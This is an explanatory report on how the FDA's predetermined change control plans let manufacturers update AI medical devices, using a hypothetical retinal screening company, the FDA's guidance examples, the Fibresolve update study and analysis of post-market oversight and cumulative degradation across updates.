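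If the new version fails its test, the protocol should require the company to record the failure and not make the change. The company may test again, however, if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to "specific aspects of the PCCP". A corrupted image file would be a fair reason to repeat the test, but an unusually difficult group of patients would not, because the test should cover such patients. The wording is somewhat open to interpretation, and the company decides whether a failure qualifies before anyone at the FDA sees the result.

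Some updates also require research on patients. To add camera B, the company must photograph people with a camera that the authorization doesn't yet cover. At the FDA's January 2025 webinar, a member of a research ethics board asked whether such studies need the agency's permission. The FDA's Aneesh Deoras answered that it depends on the device, but that most studies would probably not need permission because they would pose no significant risk. Deoras added that a change whose study did need permission would probably be too significant for a plan.

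### The legal force of the plan

Unlike the guidance, an authorized plan has legal force, because it is part of the device's authorization. If a company does not or cannot follow its plan, which the FDA calls a deviation, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded". These are legal categories and don't imply that the product is contaminated or falsely named. Federal law prohibits companies from shipping such a device across state lines, and the FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

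The FDA lists failure to meet a performance criterion as an example of a deviation. The legal danger presumably comes from releasing a version that failed, because a company that records the failure and keeps selling the old version is following its protocol. Taken literally, the example could also cover a version that failed in the laboratory and never reached a clinic. A company can also file an ordinary submission for a change its plan covers, which the FDA doesn't count as a deviation.

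The FDA also wants users to know that the device can change. The labeling should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan, and after an update it should describe the new version's performance. It should leave out changes that the company hasn't made yet, because a clinic that read about camera B too early might start using it before anyone had tested it with the device.

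### Changing the plan

The retinal company would generally need a new marketing submission to widen the specificity margin in its plan from 3 points to 5, because the FDA regards a change to the plan as a change to the device. The same applies if a company wants to add a plan to a device it already sells.

If the FDA has already authorized a plan for a 510(k) device, the company may be able to amend the plan through a "special 510(k)", a submission for changes to its own product that it can evaluate with well-established methods. Ropes & Gray reads the guidance as ruling out this route for a device's first plan, but Jessica Paulsen said in the FDA webinar only that a first plan "may be difficult" to establish this way because of the amount of information the agency has to review. For an amended plan, the FDA recommends submitting a marked-up copy and intends to focus on the changes.

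A plan is also tied to the version of the device that the FDA authorized it with. If the retinal company makes a significant change outside the plan, such as adding glaucoma detection, it needs a new submission for the device, which must include the plan again if the company wants to keep using one. The FDA has a reason to review the device and plan together because the new function could make the old tests inadequate.

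These rules benefit companies that can predict what they will need. The retinal company would have to choose its second camera, design a study for it and set the margins, perhaps years before using any of them. If camera B went out of production before the company had added it, much of that work would be wasted. Ropes & Gray notes that a plan takes substantial work at the start and that it is not yet clear whether companies will make changes faster as a result.

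### Why competitors are compared with the earlier version

A competitor can use the retinal software as a predicate only in the version the FDA reviewed. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* gives no reason for this rule, but the FDA has examined the evidence for that version, while the company holds the test results for later updates. If an updated version could serve as a predicate, the FDA could authorize another company's device based on the first company's judgment that its update had passed its own test.

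The rule applies to cameras as well as accuracy. Suppose the company adds camera B under its plan, and a competitor wants to sell software for the same camera. The competitor can name the original device as its predicate, but only as a program for camera A, so it must justify the use of camera B with its own evidence. It also can't use the first company's plan. To make similar changes under a plan, it must get its own authorized with its device.

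A new 510(k) clearance would make the updated version eligible as a predicate. If the company later seeks one, it should summarize the changes it has already made under the plan, so that the FDA understands how the device now performs. The FDA does not intend to review again whether those changes were adequate. It must still find the current device substantially equivalent to its predicate, which provides some protection, but an update can become part of the standard for later products without the FDA having examined the full test results behind it.

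## Which changes can be approved in advance, and which need a new decision?

The hypothetical retinal company needs a new submission to add glaucoma detection because its plan doesn't list that change. The plan probably couldn't have listed it, because the FDA accepts only some kinds of change in a plan. Any other significant change needs a new decision.

### What a plan may include

In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA names three kinds of change that may be suitable for an AI device:

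- Measured performance. The company retrains the model on new data from the same population, with the same type and range of input signal, for example to reduce false alarms.
- Inputs and compatible equipment. The company makes the software work with another make of scanner or a new operating system. It may also make "limited" changes involving new types of input, such as giving the model each patient's age.
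- Certain changes of use. The company retrains the model on newly available data about one group of patients already on the label, then labels the device for that group specifically.

The list isn't complete, and the agency may accept a change for one device and refuse it for another. But the company must intend every change to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and must describe it specifically. The company must also be able to check that the new version meets its specifications and works for the people who will use it. A plan to "support future imaging technologies" would fail, because nobody could yet design a study to test the change.

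The changed device must also keep its intended use. For a 510(k) device, this follows from the statute, because substantial equivalence to the predicate requires the same intended use. The FDA generally wants the indications for use to stay the same too, because it finds most changes to them hard to assess in advance. The main exception is naming additional equipment, such as a second camera. The 2023 draft was stricter about changes to the indications, and King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) describes the final version as moving away from a clear prohibition.

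The FDA's August 2024 draft guidance for all devices, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance*, adds a risk test. A plan may include a change that significantly alters an existing risk, but generally not one that could introduce a new risk. For example, retraining a retinopathy detector changes the risk of missed cases, which the FDA considered when it authorized the device. Adding glaucoma detection introduces a risk that the FDA has not considered for that device, because the device could miss glaucoma in a patient who has it.

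The draft also lists changes that are generally unsuitable, including new patient populations, a switch from prescription to over-the-counter use, and fixes for a recall or safety issue. The FDA still listed this document as a draft in May 2026. The AI guidance doesn't include the new-risk test, but the FDA reasons similarly in one of the guidance's examples.

### The hypothetical cases

The AI guidance ends with six hypothetical devices, each with one change that the company can make under its plan and at least one that it can't. When a change needs a new submission, the FDA usually says only that the plan didn't list it and that it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This doesn't explain whether the company could have included the change in its plan, so readers have to work that out from the general tests.

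One of the devices is an intensive care monitor whose software analyzes signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the company to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided sensitivity stays within a set margin. One retraining changes neither the false-alarm rate nor the sensitivity, but the company notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The company wants to add prediction to the indications for use.

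The FDA requires a new submission because the plan has no methods for testing predictions. The company tests detection by checking whether the alarm sounds when a patient becomes unstable. To test prediction, it must decide how far ahead an alarm may come, follow patients for that long, and decide how to score an alarm if staff treat the patient, who then never becomes unstable. The alarm would also mean something different to staff. A nurse who hears it and finds a stable patient may think it was false and respond more slowly to the next one.

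The version in this case didn't reduce false alarms, so it hadn't achieved the planned improvement anyway. The case leaves open whether the company could use the plan to release a version that did reduce them and could also predict instability. It arguably could if it left the label unchanged, because the FDA's reasoning focuses on the new claim. But if the alarms now came earlier, they would affect care whatever the label said. The company might not even know that the version could predict instability, because a protocol written to test detection doesn't require anyone to look for unexpected abilities, and a foundation model may have many of them.

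Another of the devices is software that analyzes photographs of skin lesions to help primary care providers diagnose them. The company wants to offer a version directly to patients, which would tell them whether to see a dermatologist. The FDA objects that this introduces "many new, unconsidered risks". A doctor can examine the rest of the skin and disregard a reassuring result that looks wrong, but a reassured patient may not make an appointment.

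Patients would also photograph different lesions. Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If doctors use it on lesions that already worry them, and 10% are cancer, one flag in three is right. If patients use it on any mole they notice, and 1% are cancer, about one flag in 23 is right. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, so a protocol that measured only those would show no difference. A plan probably couldn't have included this change, which closely resembles the switch to over-the-counter use that the draft for all devices rules out.

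The feeding-tube software reads hospital patients' chest X-rays and moves those with a probably misplaced tube up the radiologist's queue. The company uses the same images to train it to find collapsed lungs, which it detects with the same sensitivity and specificity as misplaced tubes. The FDA still requires a new submission because the authorization and the plan rest on evidence about tubes. Equal sensitivity and specificity don't make the two functions equally safe, since collapsed lungs and misplaced tubes differ in prevalence and consequences. The images also come from patients who were having a feeding tube checked, so they provide little evidence of how well the software would find collapsed lungs in, say, an emergency department.

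Finding a second condition is a new purpose, so this change probably couldn't have gone into the plan either. But the new submission might not be very difficult, because the FDA has already cleared other programs that flag collapsed lungs.

The table covers several of the FDA's other examples. The last column is an inference from the general tests, except where the example's plan already included the change.

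| Device | Change | New submission? | Could a plan include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera specifications | No | Yes, it did |
| Skin-lesion software | A thermal camera | Yes | Unclear, because it records heat instead of visible light |
| Shoulder ultrasound aid | A claim of better performance in some of the children already on the label | Yes | Probably |
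| Cancer-imaging system | Image processing 20% faster, with equivalent accuracy | No | Yes, it did |
| Cancer-imaging system | Patients outside the intended population | Yes | Probably not |
| Cancer-imaging system | A different dose of the imaging drug | Yes | Not under this guidance, which excludes changes to the drug |

The ultrasound company could probably have avoided the submission by listing this change in a predetermined change control plan, since the FDA accepts some label changes for a group within the indicated population.

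The cases suggest that a plan can authorize a company to improve how its device performs its existing task, or to make it work with more equipment, but not to give it a new task or extend it to a new group of people. This is a rule of thumb, and the draft guidance for all devices partly exempts some changes that allow home use. Much also depends on how broadly the FDA defines the task. When it cleared EyeArt, it accepted that a separate result for vision-threatening disease fell within the same intended use as IDx-DR's single result. A company with a broadly worded intended use has more room for planned changes.

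### From assistive to autonomous

A plan almost certainly can't authorize a change from assistive to autonomous software, though this is an inference, because none of the FDA's hypothetical cases involves that change. The FDA treats software that supports a reader and software that replaces one as different types of device. Removing the reader also introduces a new risk, since nobody remains to catch the software's mistakes. The nearest example is the skin-lesion tool for patients, where the company removes the clinician between the software and the patient.

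The usual tests in a plan compare the new software with the old, so they would also miss the effect of removing the radiologist. Suppose an assistive program analyzes X-rays of 1,000 patients with a disease. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it misses 100 of them. If radiologists catch 80 of those, 20 patients go undiagnosed. The company then retrains the program and raises its sensitivity to 95%. It now misses 50 patients, and if radiologists still catch four in five, 10 go undiagnosed. But if the hospital uses the new program without radiologists, all 50 go undiagnosed, compared with 20 when radiologists worked with the old program.

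Removing the human reader would change the software's intended use even if the plan set a specific, testable condition for it, such as a trial in which the software, working alone, reached 95% sensitivity. The FDA also considered more than accuracy when it authorized IDx-DR, including how slowly retinopathy progresses. A sensitivity threshold can't replace that judgment, and the circumstances could be different by the time the company met it.

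The new submission would be easier in fields where the FDA has already authorized an autonomous program. For example, a company with an assistive retinopathy program could name IDx-DR or one of its successors as a predicate. The FDA appears never to have authorized an autonomous program for chest X-rays, so a company with an assistive one would probably need a De Novo request.

### Updates that software makes by itself

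So far the company's engineers have retrained the model, tested it and released it. Software could also do this automatically as new data arrive. The FDA will consider plans for such updates, and Nicholas Petrick confirmed at its January 2025 webinar that the guidance covers continuously learning devices. The agency warns that automatic updates are more complex, urges companies to discuss them before filing, and suggests "boundaries or guardrails" on how far the software may change.

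It doesn't specify those guardrails, and some would be much easier to review than others. If a company let a patient monitor adjust only its alarm threshold, and only between two values, it could test both ends of the range and several points between them before the FDA made its decision. A company that let the software retrain its whole network couldn't test every possible result, because the network could change in too many ways. It would need a guardrail on performance instead, such as an automatic test that each new version must pass before it is used on patients.

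The law firm King & Spalding doubts that the guidance really supports continuous learning. The guidance calls for companies to verify and validate the entire device after each change, which is hard for software that changes constantly. The firm also notes that an international standard defines continuous learning as incremental training while a system is in operation, while the FDA's glossary adds that changes typically go through a well-defined validation process. The firm suggests that companies might automate the required checks, perhaps with separate software, but warns that they may never recover the development costs if the FDA isn't satisfied.

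The complaint is accurate, but the FDA has good reason to insist on testing. Under a plan, the company's test replaces the agency's review, so an untested update would reach patients without being tested or reviewed.

Another problem with autonomous diagnosis is that the software needs correct answers to learn from. Clinics' records rarely show missed cases, so retinal software that learned from them would get corrections for its false alarms but few for its misses, and it might gradually flag fewer patients. An intensive care monitor gets answers sooner, because patients either become unstable or don't. But prompt treatment can prevent the instability and make a correct alarm look false.

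It is unclear whether the FDA has authorized any plan for automatic updates. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing medical AI after release, describes marketed AI devices as generally locked. Caption Health's plan excluded learning in the field. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the update to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs, was also a change to a locked device.

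China requires companies to keep models locked while in use, and it also restricts retraining by engineers. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that if a company retrains a model on new data and its performance changes by a statistically significant amount, the company must return to the regulator. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan often allows a company to release a significant improvement without returning to the FDA.

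### Updates that differ by site

A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals. The FDA asks the company to explain which local conditions justify a separate version, and to give each site the labeling for the version it uses.

The agency's example is software that recommends ventilator settings. The company retrains it for patients with a particular condition, on whom it previously had too little data, and tailors it to individual sites. It uses the plan's criteria to check the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and releases the update only where it applies. It also updates the labeling to explain how the model accounts for local experience and how common the condition is. Because the company followed its plan, it doesn't need a new submission.

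Local versions make sense when hospitals differ in their equipment or patients, but a single site may have too few patients to test one properly. If a clinic screens 1,000 people a year for retinopathy and 10% have it, it sees 100 cases. It would need six years to collect the 600 cases that the invented retinal company used to test one update. The company could combine data from similar clinics, but each added clinic would make the result less specific to any one of them.

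As with automatic updates, it is unclear whether the FDA has authorized a plan of this kind. The ventilator software is hypothetical, like every other device in the guidance's examples.

### Too narrow or too loose?

*Indeterminate Change* (Lenz, Baumhardt and Javitt, 2024) argues that the FDA's draft guidance for all devices allows fewer kinds of change than Congress did. Under the FDA's older guidance, a change needs a new 510(k) if it introduces a new risk or significantly modifies an existing one. Congress created change control plans to spare companies such submissions, so the paper concludes that both kinds of change should be eligible for a plan. The statute doesn't exclude changes that introduce new risks, and it doesn't limit the number of changes in a plan, though the FDA recommends keeping the number small.

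They also point to examples in the draft that seem inconsistent with the purpose of a plan. The draft allows a plan to cover a new version of a product whose dimensions fall within the range already authorized, which a company could probably add without a submission. But it rules out a significant redesign of a circuit board in a hospital monitor, although the redesign doesn't appear to introduce a new risk.

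Their legal argument is strong, particularly for devices with premarket approval, where the statute requires only that the device be safe and effective without the changes. But the statute leaves the decision to the FDA, and the agency's caution about new risks is reasonable. A company designs its tests around the hazards it knows about, so it is more likely to overlook something when a hazard is new. The rule is harder to defend when a company has identified the new risk and described a good test for it.

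Even if the FDA were more generous, a plan would cover only changes the company can anticipate when it applies. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses the European Commission's proposal to adopt similar plans, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) object that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes. Caption Health had this difficulty early on, when it needed a new clearance within weeks of getting its plan. A company in that position gains little from having a plan, though the only drawback is the work of writing it.

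The limits may also be too loose. The FDA allows "limited" changes involving new types of input but doesn't define "limited". Its own example is giving a retinal model the patient's age, which adds a single number. Age could help the model recognize that a shiny retina in a young person is healthy. But the model could also learn that young people rarely have the disease, and start to miss those who do. Overall sensitivity might still rise, because most cases are in older people. A small change to the data can therefore have a large effect on some patients, and the guidance doesn't make clear whether "limited" refers to the change in data or its effect on patients.

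The looseness matters less than it might seem, because a company can't rely on the word "limited" to release a change. It needs an authorized plan that names the new input and the test, and in this example the FDA could require separate test results for younger patients. But vague guidance makes it hard for companies to predict what the agency will accept, and one review team may be stricter than another. Freyer and colleagues observe from US experience that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap because it doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give about its planned changes, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

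## How have manufacturers used these plans, and who checks the updates?

Most AI devices don't have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

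### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found predetermined change control plans for 28 of 168 devices authorized in 2024, 15 of them in radiology. For 2025, Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* (2025) counted plans for 30 of 295 devices, though the firm used AI to identify the devices and warns that its numbers may be a little off. A radiology review, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 34 AI devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025.

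| Count | Devices covered | Number | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | AI devices, 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| Almarie and colleagues | AI devices, 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics | AI devices, 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10.2% |
| *Evaluating Transparency* | Radiology AI devices, 2015–2025 | 870 | 34 | 3.9% |

These figures can't all be right. Almarie and colleagues found 15 radiology devices with plans in 2024 alone, but the radiology review leaves only 12 for the years before 2025. Almarie and colleagues' total of 168 devices for 2024 also looks low. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports 331 authorizations in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues counted 223 in 2023. If the total for 2023 through 2025 is 794, about 240 devices were authorized in 2024, and 28 plans among 240 devices would be 12%.

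The FDA's own records cause some of the confusion. The radiology review found that for 9 of the 34 devices, the agency's public database showed no plan although the device summary described one, so a count that relied on the database would be too low. The true share of devices authorized with a plan in 2024 and 2025 is probably near one in ten. None of the counts covers devices authorized in 2026.

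The planned changes are mostly modest. In radiology, companies most often plan to retrain on new data, make the software work with more equipment, or optimize the algorithm. According to the radiology review, 170 devices across all fields of medicine had plans, and only about a third of those contained AI.

It isn't clear why so few companies use plans. Dabek and colleagues found that both experienced and inexperienced manufacturers had obtained them, and concluded that there must be unidentified barriers. One likely reason is that a small company can't be sure a plan will be worth the effort. About two-thirds of AI device makers have only one authorized device, according to AuntMinnie. The median review in 2025 took 142 days by Innolitics' count, so a plan saves nearly five months of waiting for each change, plus the work of filing. But the company gets that benefit only if it later makes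 the change it predicted. A start-up that doesn't yet know whether hospitals will buy its product may reasonably put off deciding whether to seek a plan.

Companies can also still file a new submission when they change a device. In 2024, 20 of the 159 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route used the special 510(k), a shorter submission for changes to a company's own product. The FDA recently denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review. The exemption would have removed much of the reason for having a plan.

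These are all counts of plans, and nobody has published a count of the updates companies have made under them. Nobody could compile one from the FDA's databases, because companies record these updates in their own files.

### The Fibresolve update

The test results for the update to Fibresolve are public, which is rare. Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA of Berkeley, California, analyzes chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and experts who read the same scans agree only moderately. When a scan is inconclusive, the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which carries some risk of death. The FDA authorized Fibresolve and its change plan in 2024. The software is meant to aid diagnosis before invasive tests, and a doctor still makes the diagnosis.

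*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes what changed between two versions of the software. Version 1 is a neural network that uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a vision transformer, a second network that divides the scan into patches and weighs how each one relates to the rest. This network also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. The software combines the two networks' results into a single yes or no. If the patient's age, sex or forced vital capacity is missing, it uses version 1 alone.

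This goes well beyond retraining, since it adds a different kind of network and three new inputs. The FDA's guidance gives age as an example of a "limited" new input, but the Fibresolve plan evidently allowed much more.

IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients, from two US centers, who were in the main study behind the original authorization. A group of specialists had settled each diagnosis, with surgical tissue samples available for 95% of patients, and 83 of the 300 had the disease. Version 2 had to meet the original requirements of a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, with a margin of 10 percentage points.

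| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases detected, all scans | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly cleared, all scans | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| Cases detected, thin-slice diagnostic scans | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Other patients correctly cleared, thin-slice diagnostic scans | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

Version 2 passed. Across all 300 patients, sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7). Neither interval comes near a 10-point loss, but both include zero, so the data are also compatible with no improvement. On thin-slice scans, the detailed kind Fibresolve is meant for, the new version detected one more case.

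The two versions gave different answers for only 10 of the 300 patients. The totals imply that version 2 was correct for eight of those and version 1 for two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so the result favors version 2 but doesn't establish an improvement. The study reports a p-value of 1.00, which would mean no sign of a difference, but that test appears to have compared how often each version answered yes, which was for 63 patients in both cases.

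Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the 10-point margin was based on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1, which for sensitivity was 31%, 10 points below the estimate. The margin therefore seems to come from the size of the original study, not from a judgment about how many more missed patients would be acceptable. Version 1 detected 41% of cases, so a version that lost 10 points would miss about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 detected. For specificity, the requirement to stay above 80% was stricter than the margin.

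Using the same patients makes the comparison fair and is far cheaper than running a new clinical study for each revision. But registries and trials collected the scans between 2005 and 2018, so the test can't measure how version 2 performs on today's scanners and patients. IMVARIA also already had version 1's results on these patients, so they were no longer a fresh test, and reusing them for later versions would weaken the evidence further.

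The update also didn't improve detection of early disease. Among patients whose lung capacity was above 75% of the expected value, each version detected only 11.8% of cases. Drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it, so early diagnosis may matter most for these patients.

Several of the study's authors work for IMVARIA, which keeps the full design and training procedure secret, so outsiders can't reproduce the result. Companies also have more reason to publish successful updates than failed ones, so Fibresolve is a poor guide to how updates usually turn out. Still, the study is decent evidence that a company can make a substantial change under a plan without losing accuracy on the original test, though it is weak evidence that patients are better off, because the measured gain is small and nobody has reported what happened after release.

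### Who sees an update

IMVARIA didn't need the FDA's approval to release version 2. A company must review and approve an update made under a plan internally, but it doesn't send the FDA the results. The record stays in the company's quality system, the procedures and records that every device maker must maintain. Since February 2026, the FDA's rules for quality systems have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains.

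The FDA expects only a summary of these updates, even in a later submission, and doesn't intend to review them again. Makers of devices with premarket approval also have to send the agency periodic reports. This requirement covers few AI products, since all 168 devices in the 2024 count by Almarie and colleagues were in class II.

An FDA inspector can ask to see the company's file on an update. This check matters because a company that broke its plan may be selling an illegal device. But an inspection may come long after the release, and the inspector also has to examine the rest of the company's quality system. The inspector can probably tell whether the company ran the promised test, but would find it harder to tell whether the test patients resembled those in the clinics now using the software.

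Failed versions are even less visible, because companies don't have to tell anyone outside about them. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuned AI models, notes that neither the FDA guidance nor the EU AI Act explicitly calls for developers to report a failure rate. A hospital that receives an update therefore can't tell whether the company's retraining usually works or this version was a lucky exception.

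### What users and the public can find out

The FDA wants companies to disclose updates in the device's labeling, which includes the user instructions. The labeling should describe what changed, how the company made the change, the data it used and how the new version performs. It should also explain how users will learn of updates, for example through a version history.

The public summary available after authorization should list the planned changes, the test methods, the performance each change must reach and how the company will inform users. Companies may leave out trade secrets. The summary does not show which of the planned changes the company has since made.

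Many summaries fall short of these recommendations. According to Eglovitch, the public records included a list of changes for 90% of the plans in the Dabek study, a protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They included all four for only 72% of the plans.

For 70% of devices with a plan to notify users of updates, manufacturers used the labeling or instructions for use. They showed a notice in the software for a third of these devices, contacted users directly for 30% and used release notes for 18%. They combined two or more methods for more than half, which is sensible because a busy clinic could overlook a revised manual.

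These percentages don't show how useful the information was. The radiology review scored the public record of each plan for completeness from 0 to 8, and the average was 5. It reports that the summaries contained no continuous performance monitoring and no drift triggers for retraining, although a few do mention some monitoring after release. The confidential plans may well contain continuous monitoring and drift triggers, but a hospital choosing between products can't check.

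A device's original performance is often missing too. Almarie and colleagues found both sensitivity and specificity in only 49 of the 168 summaries from 2024. These measures don't suit some of the other devices, such as those that sharpen images. But for many diagnostic products, hospitals have no published baseline for judging an update. Only 26 summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the test patients, so outsiders could rarely tell whether an update had made a device less accurate for one group.

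Older devices have similar gaps. Radiology Business' *Fewer than 30% of FDA-cleared AI devices share key safety, adverse event* describes an analysis of 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Key safety information was not public for most of them before authorization.

### How a bad update would come to light

Suppose the invented retinal company releases a retrained version that passed its test but does worse in clinics. Sensitivity falls from 87% to 80%, while specificity stays at 90%. In a clinic that screens 1,000 people a year, 100 of whom have the disease, the software would now miss 20 patients a year instead of 13. The clinic wouldn't notice, because its positive results would fall only from about 177 a year to about 170, and chance alone would often move the number by more than seven from one year to the next.

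Adverse-event reports probably wouldn't reveal the problem. Companies must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctions in a way that could do so if the malfunction recurred. Most of the 20 missed patients have early disease and feel well. At next year's screening, a doctor who sees the damage may assume it developed since the last visit. According to *AEGIS*, a gradual loss of performance isn't a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse-event database can't capture it. Most false alarms wouldn't appear there either, since a patient who sees a specialist and turns out to be healthy has no injury to report.

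Problems are easier to catch in assistive software than in autonomous software, because a radiologist who reads every image may notice that the program has started to miss things and can complain to the company.

The company can detect a drop in positive results more easily than any single clinic. If it pooled results from 100 clinics like this one, it would see positive results fall from about 17,700 a year to 17,000, far more than chance would explain. It still wouldn't know the reason, because the number would also fall if fewer patients had the disease, as tends to happen after the first year of a successful screening program.

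To find out, the company would have to pay experts to grade eye photographs from patients whom the software had cleared. Among 1,000 such patients for each version, the experts would find about 16 missed cases with the old software and 24 with the new, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 5,000 patients for each version, they would find about 79 and 120, and the decline would be fairly clear, but they would have to grade photographs from 10,000 people, nearly all of them healthy. A company could afford to do this occasionally, but few would do it without being asked. The FDA can ask for this check when it reviews a plan's update procedures.

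After finding the problem, the company can restore the previous version if it kept a working copy. Fibresolve contains version 1 as its fallback, so going back should be simple. But restoring the old version doesn't help patients who have already received a false all-clear. If 100 clinics had used the worse retinal software for six months, it would have missed about 1,000 cases, 350 more than the old version would have. If the clinics had stored the photographs and recorded which version analyzed them, the company could run the old version on them and ask the clinics to call back the patients it flagged. Without those records, the clinics might have to screen everyone again.

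People disagree about whether this calls for new rules. AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, stresses in its *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025) that AI devices already come under the same adverse-event and quality-system rules as other devices. This is true, but adverse-event reporting depends on someone noticing harm, and a missed diagnosis can easily go unnoticed.

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes extra surveillance only for AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, leaving the rest to the existing rules. Autonomous diagnostic software that changes under a plan seems to fit that description, since a missed diagnosis reaches the patient directly and retraining can have effects the manufacturer didn't expect. A program that measures the heart for a cardiologist to check would need less surveillance.

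The radiology review recommends requiring companies to report their monitoring measures and triggers in a standard form as a condition of getting a plan. This would add little work, because a company with a good plan has already written these things down. It would also let hospitals see which companies intend to look for missed cases. But a published trigger helps only if somebody collects the data needed to tell when it has been met.

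### What recalls show

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarizes a study of recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been involved in a total of 182 recall events, or about three each. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. A recalled product can stay on the market, and for software a recall often means that the company corrects the fault.

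About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. One explanation is that some devices reach the market with faults that a larger clinical test would have found. But the number of AI devices has grown so quickly that many of the 950 were still new when the study ended, so any recalls of those devices had to be early. The figure would be more informative if it covered only devices that had been on sale for several years.

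The study shows that companies and the FDA find some diagnostic errors after release. The low share of recalled devices is only partly reassuring, because it excludes undetected errors. The study doesn't show whether updates under plans cause recalls, because very few AI devices had a plan by November 2024.

### The FDA's capacity to check

The FDA has more AI devices to oversee each year and fewer staff. The number of devices passed 1,500 by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, puts the agency's workforce reductions at about 15%. Rost doesn't break this down by type of work, so it isn't clear how many of the lost staff reviewed software or inspected its makers.

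There is little sign so far that the cuts have slowed reviews. Almarie and colleagues found a median review time of 151 days for AI devices cleared through a 510(k) in 2024, and Innolitics found a median of 142 days in 2025. The two counts cover somewhat different sets of devices, so the apparent improvement may not be real, but reviews clearly did not slow sharply.

The FDA's work after authorization is more vulnerable than its review beforehand, because companies waiting for clearance complain about delays, while nobody is waiting for the FDA to read the record of an update. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and rates the FDA as strong on accountability and on its power to correct faulty systems, largely because it can order recalls and withdraw authorizations. Rost also finds that the FDA monitors products less strongly after authorization than it reviews them before, and that it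 relies heavily on manufacturers to report their own problems. These ratings are one analyst's judgment, though the point about self-reporting fits how updates work under a plan.

Change control plans appeal to the FDA, which is short of staff, because the agency reviews a method for making updates once instead of reviewing every update. They also make inspections and monitoring more important, because without them the FDA would be unlikely to find an update that passed the company's test but did badly in clinics.

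## Can a series of updates that each pass their test make a device worse?

A series of updates can make a device worse if each version is compared only with the one before it. If a plan lets each new version lose up to 10 points of sensitivity against its predecessor, a device that starts at 87% could fall to 77%, then 67%, then 57%, with every update passing its test. If the company instead compares every version with the original, sensitivity can't fall below 77%, however many updates it makes. IMVARIA used a 10-point margin between the two versions of Fibresolve, but it also required sensitivity of at least 30%, which would limit the total decline.

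A version that really was 10 points worse would rarely pass, because the whole confidence interval has to lie within the margin, but small losses pass easily. If the invented retinal company, with its 3-point margin for specificity, compared each version only with the current one on 1,400 healthy test patients, a version that was truly 1 point worse would pass about 84% of the time. If ten retrainings in a row each produced a version 1 point worse than the current one, about eight would pass, and specificity would drop from 90% to about 82%. Among 1,000 people screened, 900 of them healthy, false alarms would rise from 90 to about 162.

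This is a good reason for the FDA's advice to compare each version with both the original and the previous one. The first comparison limits the total loss, and the second protects improvements that patients already have.

### Many chances to pass

Even with the right comparison, a bad version can pass by chance, and this becomes more likely as a company runs more tests. If each test passes a barely unacceptable version 5% of the time and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is about 40%. With fifty versions it is 92%. Much worse versions pass less often, so most of the bad versions that pass will be only slightly worse than the plan allows.

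The FDA may review a plan that has a single test with a reasonable error rate, but the risk to patients depends on how many times the company will run that test. This is one reason to ask companies how often they expect to update their devices.

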